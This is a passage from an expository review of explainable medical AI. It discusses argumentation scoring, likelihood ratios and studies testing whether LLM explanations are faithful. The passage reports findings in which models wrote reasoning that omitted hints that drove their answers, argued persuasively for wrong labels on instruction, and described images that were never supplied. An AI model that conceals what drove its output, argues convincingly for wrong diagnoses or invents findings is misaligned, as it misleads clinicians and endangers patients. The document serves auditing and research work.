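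The physician then looks in the patient's mouth and finds that the cut runs along the side of the tongue. Her observation becomes argument D, which attacks C. D is in and C is out, so A and B are deadlocked again. The system has responded to her objection, and she can trace which argument changed the result. But the deadlock is a poor answer, since a bite on the side of the tongue is much stronger evidence than a pale face, and attacks in Dung's framework have no strengths to reflect that difference. Baroni and colleagues warn against treating the framework as self-sufficient, because someone still has to construct the arguments beforehand and work out the conclusions afterwards.

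Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a version with strengths. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and arguments can support as well as attack. For an argument with base score *b*, let *a* be the combined strength of its attackers and *s* that of its supporters. Its final strength is:

- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attackers are stronger,
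- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) otherwise.

The strengths of several attackers, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, combine to 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, and the strengths of supporters combine in the same way.

Scoring the arguments breaks the deadlock. With invented base scores, "she fainted" starts at 0.5, the pallor that supports it at 0.6, and the tongue bite that attacks it at 0.8. The bite's location at the tip, which attacks the bite, starts at 0.9. This lowers the bite's score to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, so "she fainted" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.76. If the bite is on the side of the tongue, nothing attacks it, so it keeps its 0.8 and "she fainted" drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.40.

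Dejl and colleagues' system, ArgEval, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An LLM reads clinical guidelines, lists the treatment options and writes arguments for and against each, with conditions. One argument against an option applies only if the tumour involves areas of the brain that control functions such as speech or movement, or if the patient scores 49 or less on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For a new patient, the system extracts the relevant facts, drops the arguments whose conditions don't hold and calculates the strengths. Its recommendations were competitive with those of an LLM that reasons in text, and it used a fraction of the computation. If a doctor corrects one of the shared arguments, the recommendation changes for every later patient the argument applies to, even if the correction is mistaken. In a case study, a correction made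 on a single patient substantially improved performance.

Like MYCIN's rules, these arguments are faithful by construction because the calculation on the screen produces the recommendation. But this doesn't extend to the base scores, which an LLM supplies, so a physician can't find out why the tongue bite scores 0.8. The arguments are also faithful only if the calculation makes the decision. If an X-ray network has already chosen "pneumonia" and a designer adds arguments afterward, they show how they support one another but reveal nothing about the network.

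### Finding the objections

Somebody also has to think of argument C. Argument schemes, which the philosopher Douglas Walton did the most to develop, help. They are standard patterns of reasoning, each with a list of critical questions that test it. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) describes a natural way to build them into a formal system. Each scheme becomes a rule that holds unless something defeats it, and each critical question points to a possible counter-argument.

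The argument pattern closest to diagnosis is the argument from sign. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) gives question templates for it, and two of them are easy to apply to the tongue bite. Is there a proven relation between tongue bites and seizures? Would something other than a seizure account for this bite more reliably? The second question directly raises the fall on the chin as another possible cause.

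A bare label fits a different pattern, the argument from expert opinion: the system is good at this kind of classification and its output is "syncope", so the patient probably fainted. Questions for testing such an argument include how credible the expert is, whether this is their field and whether other experts agree. The physicians in Liedeker and colleagues' study raised much the same concern when they complained that nobody had told them how reliable the system was. Two features of the patient, however well chosen, do not show how reliable the system is.

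Other researchers have developed schemes for specific medical purposes. *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021) applies them to treatment decisions, and *ArgMed-Agents* (2024) uses clinical schemes to structure a discussion between LLM agents. With any such scheme, an objection of a kind that nobody listed will not come up. A critical question prompts someone to look for a weakness, but the system still needs the medical knowledge to find it.

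The European project ANTIDOTE aimed to combine schemes of this kind with neural networks. *HiTZ@Antidote* (Agerri, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for a system that a student clinician could question about a patient. A prediction model would assign diagnosis codes, an argument model would select reasons from the case and from outside sources, and an interaction model would conduct the conversation. The system was meant to argue for its own diagnosis and against the alternatives, using statements about the evidence, highlighted parts of the data, similar cases and rejections of other choices.

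The project first produced a dataset of 622 questions from Spain's residency entrance exam, with comments by volunteer doctors on why the right answer is right and the others are wrong. Earlier medical exam datasets didn't explain the wrong answers, so this one is useful for teaching a model to rule things out. But training on these comments teaches a model how doctors argue about an exam question, not how to report what drove its own prediction. An argument that misrepresented what drove the prediction could also pass the planned evaluation, which would measure how much the generated text overlapped with reference arguments and have medical students judge whether the reasons were acceptable, relevant and sufficient and could answer doubts.

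### Text written by a language model

An LLM can write an argument without a feature list, scheme or table of attacks. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so it matters whether the LLM writes the reasons or the label first.

If the reasons come first, the model generates them from the case and then generates the label from the case and the reasons together:

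*P*(reasons | case) × *P*(label | case, reasons)

If the label comes first, the order is reversed:

*P*(label | case) × *P*(reasons | case, label)

The reasons can influence the label only in the first arrangement. In the second, the label already exists when the reasons are generated, and it may come from the same LLM or from a separate classifier.

Having the model reason before it classifies makes faithful reasoning possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dejl and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning failed to mention factors that affected their answers. For example, if the referral letter for a blackout patient is headed "query epilepsy", the model could follow the heading, answer "seizure", and fill its reasoning with remarks about the EEG and the fall without mentioning the heading. This approach also requires the LLM to do the classifying, so it won't work for a hospital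 that already has a validated image model and only wants to add explanations.

Writing reasons for a label someone has already chosen is attractive because it works with any classifier. However, the model can also write reasons for a wrong label, because *P*(reasons | case, label) is defined for every label. An instruction to explain why the patient has X presupposes X, so the model writes text that resembles a good explanation of X, and most patient records contain something consistent with X.

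The Monopoly player's record shows how easy this is. Each of these short cases, written for illustration, uses only what the record contains:

- For an epileptic seizure: the patient lost consciousness and fell, about a year after a similar event. An earlier EEG was suspicious for epilepsy, and the latest one has an isolated slow wave over the right temporal lobe.
- For a psychogenic seizure: in the earlier event the patient hyperventilated and felt cramp in the fingers. The patient has no typical risk factors for epilepsy, and the EEG shows no clear epileptic pattern.
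- For syncope: the patient stood up, felt weak at the knees and blacked out for less than 20 seconds without any jerking, then was quickly oriented again.

All three would pass a fact-check, but the case for epilepsy misleads by omission. According to the same record, the suspicious patterns on the earlier EEG can be read as a sign of drowsiness, and the isolated slow wave is not enough for a diagnosis. It is easier to mislead this way with a longer record, because the writer has more to choose from.

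A physician can still learn from such an argument if it mentions a finding she had overlooked. But she should hardly trust the label more just because the argument is convincing. A convincing argument supports the label only to the extent that the model argues more convincingly for right labels than for wrong ones. A developer can measure this by having the model argue for both right and wrong labels and asking physicians to tell which arguments are which.

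A designer can restrict the LLM to phrasing the features that LIME found, which makes the text about as faithful as the feature list. ANTIDOTE planned a similar approach, with an LLM guided by the pieces of text that had contributed to the prediction. *From Answers to Arguments* has an LLM generate candidates for each of Toulmin's parts, including the rebuttal. Readers can notice an empty or weak rebuttal more easily than an omission in flowing prose.

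### Stating how strong a reason is

All three methods tend to produce reasons of unknown strength. "She bit her tongue" might settle the diagnosis or barely affect it. Medicine has a standard measure for this, the likelihood ratio, which divides how often a finding occurs in people with one condition by how often it occurs in people with another:

*likelihood ratio* = *P*(finding | seizure) / *P*(finding | syncope)

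A ratio above 1 favours seizure, a ratio below 1 favours syncope, and a ratio of 1 means that the finding is useless for choosing between them. NICE's *Appendix D3*, part of the evidence behind a British guideline on blackouts, collects the counts from several studies:

| Finding | Seizure patients with it | Syncope patients with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut tongue, one study | 17 of 41 | 3 of 53 | 7.33 |
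| Cut tongue, another study | 23 of 51 | 6 of 219 | 16.46 |
| Cut on the side of the tongue | 8 of 34 | 0 of 74 (45 with syncope and 29 with other non-epileptic episodes) | 36.43 |
| Bedwetting | 12 of 51 | 8 of 219 | 6.44 |
| Pale face, seen by a witness | 14 of 37 | 43 of 52 | 0.46 |
| Blackout with prolonged sitting or standing | 1 of 51 | 87 of 219 | 0.05 |

Using a likelihood ratio means converting the probability before the finding into odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio, and converting the result back into a probability. In an invented example, a quarter of a clinic's blackout patients have had a seizure. *Value of tongue biting in the differential diagnosis* (2012) pooled two studies, with 75 epilepsy patients and 98 people with syncope, and found a ratio of 8.17 for a bitten tongue.

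- Prior odds of seizure: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33
- Posterior odds: 0.33 × 8.17 = 2.72
- Posterior probability: 2.72 / (1 + 2.72) = 73%

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.97 to 22.46, so the probability of a seizure could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. A system could report this as "The bitten tongue favours a seizure over a faint by about 8 to 1, but the true ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 22." A physician can dispute that by asking which patients the number comes from, or by arguing that a quarter is the wrong starting probability for someone of this age.

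The absence of a finding needs its own likelihood ratio. In the same meta-analysis, the ratio for an unbitten tongue is 0.695, which lowers the probability of a seizure only from 25% to 19%. Two-thirds of the epilepsy patients had not bitten their tongues. A template for ruling out a diagnosis would sound as firm with "no tongue bite" as with a much stronger finding, and including the ratio would show the difference.

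The ratio also allows a more precise treatment of undercutting. When the physician learns that the bite is at the tip, she can replace the ratio for tongue bites in general with the ratio for bites at the tip, rather than deleting the argument. Nobody has a good estimate of the ratio for tip bites. If it is 1, the bite no longer affects her estimate, and the pallor (0.46) lowers it from 25% to about 13%. If the bite is on the side, the best estimate of the ratio is 36, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 613, because no one in the comparison group had such a bite and the calculation has to add half a patient to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

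The LLM must also match each number to the finding it describes. Furlan and colleagues give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 96% and a likelihood ratio of 8.17 for biting the side of the tongue, but the meta-analysis reports those figures for tongue biting in general. An LLM that relied on Furlan and colleagues' review would cite a real source for a mislabelled number. The ratio also compares seizures with syncope, so it can't be used to judge whether the attack was psychogenic.

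Multiplying several ratios is valid only if the findings are independent among people with the same diagnosis. Multiplying the ratios for a bitten tongue and a wet bed would raise the clinic patient's probability of a seizure from 25% to 95%. But both tend to occur in the same violent convulsions, so using the full 6.44 for the second finding overstates the evidence. The usual remedy is to fit all the weights at once. *Historical criteria that distinguish syncope from seizures* (2002), the source of several ratios in the table, did this with 38 variables, and bedwetting was no longer a significant predictor. When the analysis also included the number and history of previous attacks, a cut tongue was no longer significant either. The study also produced a simple point score that classified 94% of patients correctly from their symptoms alone. The system can state each item's points as the strength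 of that reason.

A Bayesian network like Liedeker and colleagues' already stores the probability of each symptom given the diagnoses. A template could therefore print a likelihood ratio where it now prints "most likely", and a fully specified network can account for some of the overlap between symptoms. With an LLM, the ratios have to come from published counts, because a number generated without a source is no better supported than a phrase like "most likely".

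An argument can be one-sided even when its ratios are correct. Suppose the clinic's patient bit her tongue, looked pale and had been standing for a long time. An argument for seizure that cites only the bite, with its ratio and source, would lead the physician to a 73% probability of seizure. Including the pallor and the standing lowers that to about 6%. Those two findings overlap, so 6% is probably too low, but the correct probability is still far below 73%. The system must therefore calculate the probability from every relevant finding in the record, including those that count against the label, before it selects which findings to show.

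## Checking that the argument is true and matches the model's reasons

An argument that weighs every finding in the record can still be wrong about what the film shows, or cite reasons that had no effect on the label. Before any clinician uses the system, a developer can check for the first fault by having experts rate the accuracy of the stated facts, and for the second by changing the input to see whether the output changes accordingly. The developer can also have the system argue for labels known to be wrong, to test how well a convincing argument indicates a correct label.

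### Rating the stated facts

Specialists can split an explanation into separate claims and check each one against the case. The emergency physician's system made claims about the patch, the width of the heart and the temperature. Each needs its own rating, because one score for the whole paragraph could hide one false claim among two true ones.

Fluent explanations often fail this check. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 20 of Gemini's 37 completely incorrect.

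Those two reviewers mostly agreed, but experts don't always. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Five clinicians rated LLM reasoning for *ClinicRealm*. When the model predicted deaths in hospital from structured records, they agreed well about accuracy and safety (0.79) but poorly about the completeness of the reasoning (0.26). When it predicted readmissions, they agreed less about accuracy and safety (0.41) than about completeness (0.67). An audit therefore needs several raters and should report how far they agreed.

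Raters who check only the stated claims will miss what the argument leaves out. *Critique of impure reason* describes clinicians' analyses of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that sometimes fixed on the first symptoms and disregarded findings that contradicted them. Raters should therefore also list the findings that count against the label and check whether the argument mentions them.

Expert time is expensive, so developers would like a language model to do the rating. This can work if the model has an expert's answer to compare with. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, a judge given such answers largely matched expert ratings of 12 models, with an average F1 score of 0.843 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). One of its errors was crediting a line of reasoning that the tested model had considered and then rejected. Using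 a judge without an expert's answer is riskier. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) varied only the explanations beside fixed answers and found that plausible ones could mislead AI judges.

### Changing the evidence and asking again

Fact-checking can't show whether a stated reason influenced the label. The deletion test, as in the example of the newborn with the single heart vessel, checks for that influence. Bolla and colleagues ran this kind of test on six LLMs with 150 medical exam questions. On average, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The share was 21.2% when the model's answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong.

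Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach right answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. But a model may also use a finding and still give the same answer without it. If the emergency patient's X-ray and his fever are each enough for "pneumonia", deleting either one leaves the label unchanged, and the test counts both as unused. This may help explain why the models scored lower on the easy questions, since easy cases tend to contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis.

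Chance can distort the result in the other direction. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the share of runs that gave the same answer averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model. Some answers would therefore have changed without any deletion. A developer should rerun the unchanged case as a control and subtract the rate at which its answers change from the rate after deletion.

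*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models from 2025. Each model answered 100 exam questions in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question on which each step relied. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Removing the quotation changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

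They also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and treat this as a sign that the model invented its reasons after the fact. That claim is weaker than it looks because the "rescue" rate covers only the questions the model first got wrong (about eight for ChatGPT), while the "damage" rate covers the other 92. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points when the quotations were removed, so the deletions did more harm than good in total. The 10% figure doesn't depend on this comparison, but as Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge, single deletions give only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

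Deleting findings in combination deals with the problem of backup evidence. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, took eight findings from each of 500 cases and gave five small open models every possible subset. They recorded the margin, meaning how strongly a model preferred one diagnosis to its nearest rival, and calculated the part of each change that came from findings acting together. For two findings A and B, this joint effect is:

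*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

Here *v* is the model's margin when its input contains only those findings. If the patch and the fever each raise the margin for pneumonia by 3 points alone, but together raise it by only 4, the joint effect is −2 and the two findings partly duplicate each other.

Five medical reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest joint effects without knowing which model had produced them. They accepted 111 as medically reasonable, called eight questionable and rejected 11. In one rejected pattern, the absence of recent travel raised support for an asthma attack. Deleting findings one at a time detected none of the 11, and deleting pairs detected four. (The 11 came from an analysis of up to three findings at a time, so nobody knows how many faults that analysis missed.)

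The margin also reveals when a finding influenced the model even though removing it doesn't change the answer. When Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, one model's preference for that diagnosis dropped sharply but its answer stayed the same. An auditor can't treat every surprising effect as a fault, because many patterns of influence are legitimate. Evidence for pneumonia, for example, should lower a model's preference for asthma.

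### Changing the reasoning, or removing the image

Another approach alters the model's written reasoning instead of the patient's data. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, had two medical image models reason about scans in writing. They changed one detail in that text, such as left to right or present to absent, and had the model continue from the altered version. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the change in 73.5% of eligible cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%.

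These figures are much higher than 10% or 23%, but they measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, whereas deletion tests measure whether it depends on a particular finding in the case. The result also depends on how the altered text is supplied. When Bhowal and colleagues supplied the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time. Both models were worst at following changes between left and right, which is worrying in a lung report.

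A model's answer can follow from its reasoning even when that reasoning isn't based on the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these invented descriptions and descriptions of real images. On six standard tests, four such models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed.

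This suggests an easy audit. The developer submits a patient's record without the X-ray, as might happen when an upload fails, and checks that the system reports the X-ray as missing. If the system describes, for example, a dense patch in the lower right lung, it has made the patch up, and its descriptions of real X-rays may also be unreliable.

Developers can also test a model by adding information that should not decide the case. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. In clinical practice, a referral letter headed "query epilepsy" is a similar hint. A developer can run each record with and without the heading to see whether the label changes and, if so, whether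 the explanation mentions the heading.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning is unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, the hint might lead a model to give more weight to the patient's jerking movements, which then produce the answer "seizure". An explanation that cites only the jerking would be incomplete but not fabricated. The omission still matters because the physician may take the system's answer as independent support for the referring doctor's suspicion, when that suspicion helped produce the answer.

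*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical LLMs and recommends extending deletion tests from multiple-choice questions to freely written lists of diagnoses. Such tests would be closer to clinical use but harder to score, because a diagnosis can move from first to third place without disappearing from the list.

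### Arguing for a wrong label

A system that passes these tests may still argue just as well when it is wrong. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested this outside medicine by telling GPT-4 to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 everyday questions. Online workers rated how convincing that answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.96 before they read the argument to 3.53 after. The workers also rated the arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Of 100 sampled arguments, 79 used evidence selectively.

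LLM arguments in favour of an answer may make it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that such arguments raised people's ratings of implausible wrong answers and lowered their ratings of right answers that had seemed highly plausible.

Physicians can judge whether the system's arguments are convincing without knowing which ones support right labels and which support wrong ones. Suppose they find 80% of the arguments for right labels convincing, and 60% of those for wrong labels. A convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. If the system's labels are right 70% of the time, reading a convincing argument should raise a physician's confidence in the label from 70% to only about 76%. If physicians also found 80% of the arguments for wrong labels convincing, a convincing argument should not raise her confidence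 at all.

The wrong labels have to be realistic. Few physicians would accept an argument that the man with the cough has a broken ankle, so including such labels would make the ratio look better than it is. The developer should use the wrong labels that the system produces on similar cases.

### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested how clinicians respond to true and false explanations for right and wrong labels. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each shown with a note on the patient's background and one finding suggested by the AI, such as "pneumonia". They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

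The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 70% of them. Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four conditions: the label alone, the label with a heat map, the label with written reasons, and the label with both. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same model produced all the labels. It chose the label first, then wrote its reasons from the label and the image.

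Three radiologists decided whether each label was right and rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for correctness. If the label was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified features of the film that would be relevant to that label. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the midpoint, which gives four kinds of explanation: high-rated or low-rated, with a right or wrong label. In this table, "mostly true" means only that an explanation scored in the upper half.

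| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly false | **Revealing:** the AI suggests atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), and its poor explanation helps clinicians notice the error | **Confusing:** the AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but its poor explanation puts clinicians off |
| Explanation mostly true | **Misleading:** the AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and its good explanation wins agreement | **Convincing:** the AI correctly suggests pneumonia and explains it well, and clinicians agree |

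Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who read only written reasons were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than when they also saw a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. In the misleading cases, written reasons made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

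Written reasons also helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with a heat map. They seem to have accepted the text more readily regardless of its quality. Text and heat map together did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, with accuracy 6.3 points above the label alone.

Participants nonetheless preferred the written reasons, ranking them best on average of the four conditions. Slightly more people put the combination first (40.0% against 38.9%), but more also put it near the bottom. Participants estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who chose the format clinicians liked best would have picked the one that did worst when the advice was wrong.

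The study's figures warrant some caution because the radiologists agreed only moderately about which labels were right, with kappas of 0.45 to 0.50, and some of the differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of combining text and heat map in the matching cases remained significant.

The misleading cases show how true statements can support a false conclusion. Blood, pus and fluid in the air sacs can all produce white patches on an X-ray. If an argument describes the patches correctly but wrongly concludes "haemorrhage", it will pass a fact-check, because the error is in the inference from patches to blood. If the patches are about as common in pneumonia as in haemorrhage, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a true description of them should not change the physician's mind.

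If developers remove false statements from the explanation of a wrong label without correcting the label, the explanation becomes misleading and clinicians lose a clue that the label is wrong. Developers should still remove false statements, because these also lead clinicians to reject right labels. But the audit has to record each explanation together with its label, and report the number of well-supported wrong labels separately from average correctness.

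Kayser and colleagues used a 2024 system that is much weaker than current models, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current models, but later work supports the general result. The 2026 citation experiment described earlier found a similar pattern in physicians who used an LLM, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive when its prediction was wrong.

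### Explanations that expose the error

When an explanation reveals a bad reason, the clinician should find it easy to notice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they deliberately built biased models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older.

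The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure that included each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. For the model that relied on age, the map highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs.

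| Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures are rounded), which was not a significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the loss. Without explanations, most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the faults obvious and expected participants to notice them.

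The heat maps may be partly to blame. A clinician who sees highlighted ribs has to infer that the model is relying on bone, that bone density reflects age, and that age is a poor substitute for signs of infection. A sentence such as "This model rated the patient as high risk mainly because he appears to be over 80" would let her see the problem directly. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better. Kayser and colleagues' apparently contrary results don't rule this out, because their text described the lungs and did not report what had driven the model. Text that faithfully reported a shortcut could have a quite different effect.

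Later studies also found limited benefits from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map did not significantly improve it further (88.5%). Other results are more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples.

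Training might have helped too. Nearly 67% of Jabbour and colleagues' participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to read the heat map as a warning. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a pilot study before which researchers briefed clinicians on how to interpret explanations. The researchers reported that the briefing helped clinicians understand the output. The pilot's reports of satisfaction and understanding don't show whether briefed clinicians reject more wrong labels.

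Even with better maps and better training, a clinician would still have the difficult task of finding a fault in the model from one patient's explanation while also trying to diagnose the patient. She can see some faults that way, such as a label based on a metal marker outside the chest. A bias about age is harder to see in one 83-year-old, who may well have pneumonia, than in a large group. Jabbour recommended that researchers look for biased behaviour before deployment. A developer with a thousand films and confirmed diagnoses can find the age bias without a heat map by comparing the model's false alarms in patients over and under 80.

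## Choosing the form of the explanation

A developer who has checked the system's facts and tested its reasons still has to choose what the physician sees alongside a classification such as "pneumonia". The options include a confidence score alone, a heat map, a few similar films, a paragraph of reasons, and a ranked list of other diagnoses. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning at length, while in the other, primary care physicians gained least from a language model's written reasons.

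### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. A case consisted of a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. Everyone else saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three forms:

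- **Standard answer** (24 radiologists): one diagnosis, usually with a few lines that restated the case, 63 words on average.
- **Differential diagnosis** (30 radiologists): the five likeliest conditions in order, with a comment on each, 209 words on average.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** (23 radiologists): one diagnosis and a walk through the findings behind it, 189 words on average.

One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The step-by-step answer gave this diagnosis, but the five-item differential began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma.

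Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The standard answer raised it by 5.0 points and the differential diagnosis by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning beat the standard answer by 7.2 points, though the confidence interval (0.3 to 14.2) barely excludes zero.

The differential did badly because radiologists trusted its first item too much. When that item was wrong, they gave it as their own diagnosis 63% of the time if the comments were accurate and 80% if they were not. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop searching for a sixth possibility. They cite research showing that people overlook missing branches in fault trees (diagrams of everything that could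 cause a breakdown). The list could also have been shorter, since the right diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three more, and never third, fourth or fifth.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists to spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the differential. Radiologists who saw the standard answer followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, which is no worse than with step-by-step reasoning. The difference between those two formats lay mostly in how often radiologists accepted right advice, and there the quality of the reasoning hardly mattered. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 91% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% of the time if it contained errors. Anyone checking the steps should have hesitated more over the faulty ones. Perhaps the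 radiologists judged the diagnosis itself, and a long explanation made a right diagnosis easier to accept. (These figures include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis alone.)

### Better advice or a better format

A bigger problem is that the three prompts changed the advice as well as its form. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step, 75% with the standard prompt, and 65% when it gave a differential, counting only the first diagnosis listed.

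A rough calculation suggests that more right answers could account for much of step-by-step reasoning's advantage. Suppose nine in ten radiologists accept right advice, and none of them would have solved the case otherwise. One extra right answer in 20 cases then raises their accuracy by at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, well over half of the 7.2-point advantage over the standard answer. Step-by-step reasoning had three more right answers than the differential, which could add up to 13.5 points, and its actual advantage was 9.7. The true effect must be smaller, because some radiologists would have solved these cases anyway and the differential often had the right diagnosis in second place. But the raw comparison still can't show how much of the advantage came from the format rather than from more accurate advice.

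Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. One was a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a radiologist making the right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. This is the better evidence for the format, but it assumes that correct advice helps about equally from case to case. In practice, correct advice helps a radiologist much less with an obvious tumour than with an obscure one.

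The other check kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and the advantage disappeared. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the differential, 90% with the standard answer and 78% without AI. The three formats did not differ significantly.

This second result is less damaging than it looks, because GPT-4's advice was almost certainly right on every case, in every format. The reported percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and the differential group could hardly have scored 96% if GPT-4 had misled them on even one. Cases without wrong advice can't show whether reasoning helps people reject wrong advice. The result does suggest that when the advice is right, the choice between a long explanation and a ranked list makes little difference.

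Adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of both the texts and the radiologists' answers also shrank the advantage of step-by-step reasoning, to 4.6 points over no AI and about 2.5 over the standard answer. That adjustment may be too strict, because it would discount the benefit of an explanation that works by making radiologists think for longer.

The experiment is a good reason to have a model like GPT-4 explain its diagnosis step by step and to show radiologists the output, but it is weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps them. A cleaner design would generate one step-by-step answer for each case and show half of the radiologists only its diagnosis. Current models are also far better than GPT-4, and because radiologists would have fewer errors to catch, the differences between formats may shrink.

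### One label in four formats

Xu and colleagues, who published their dermatology experiments in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, came closer to that cleaner design. An image classifier diagnosed each photograph, and its label then appeared in one of four formats:

- the label alone, with a confidence score
- the label with a heat map
- the label with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis
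- the label with reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images

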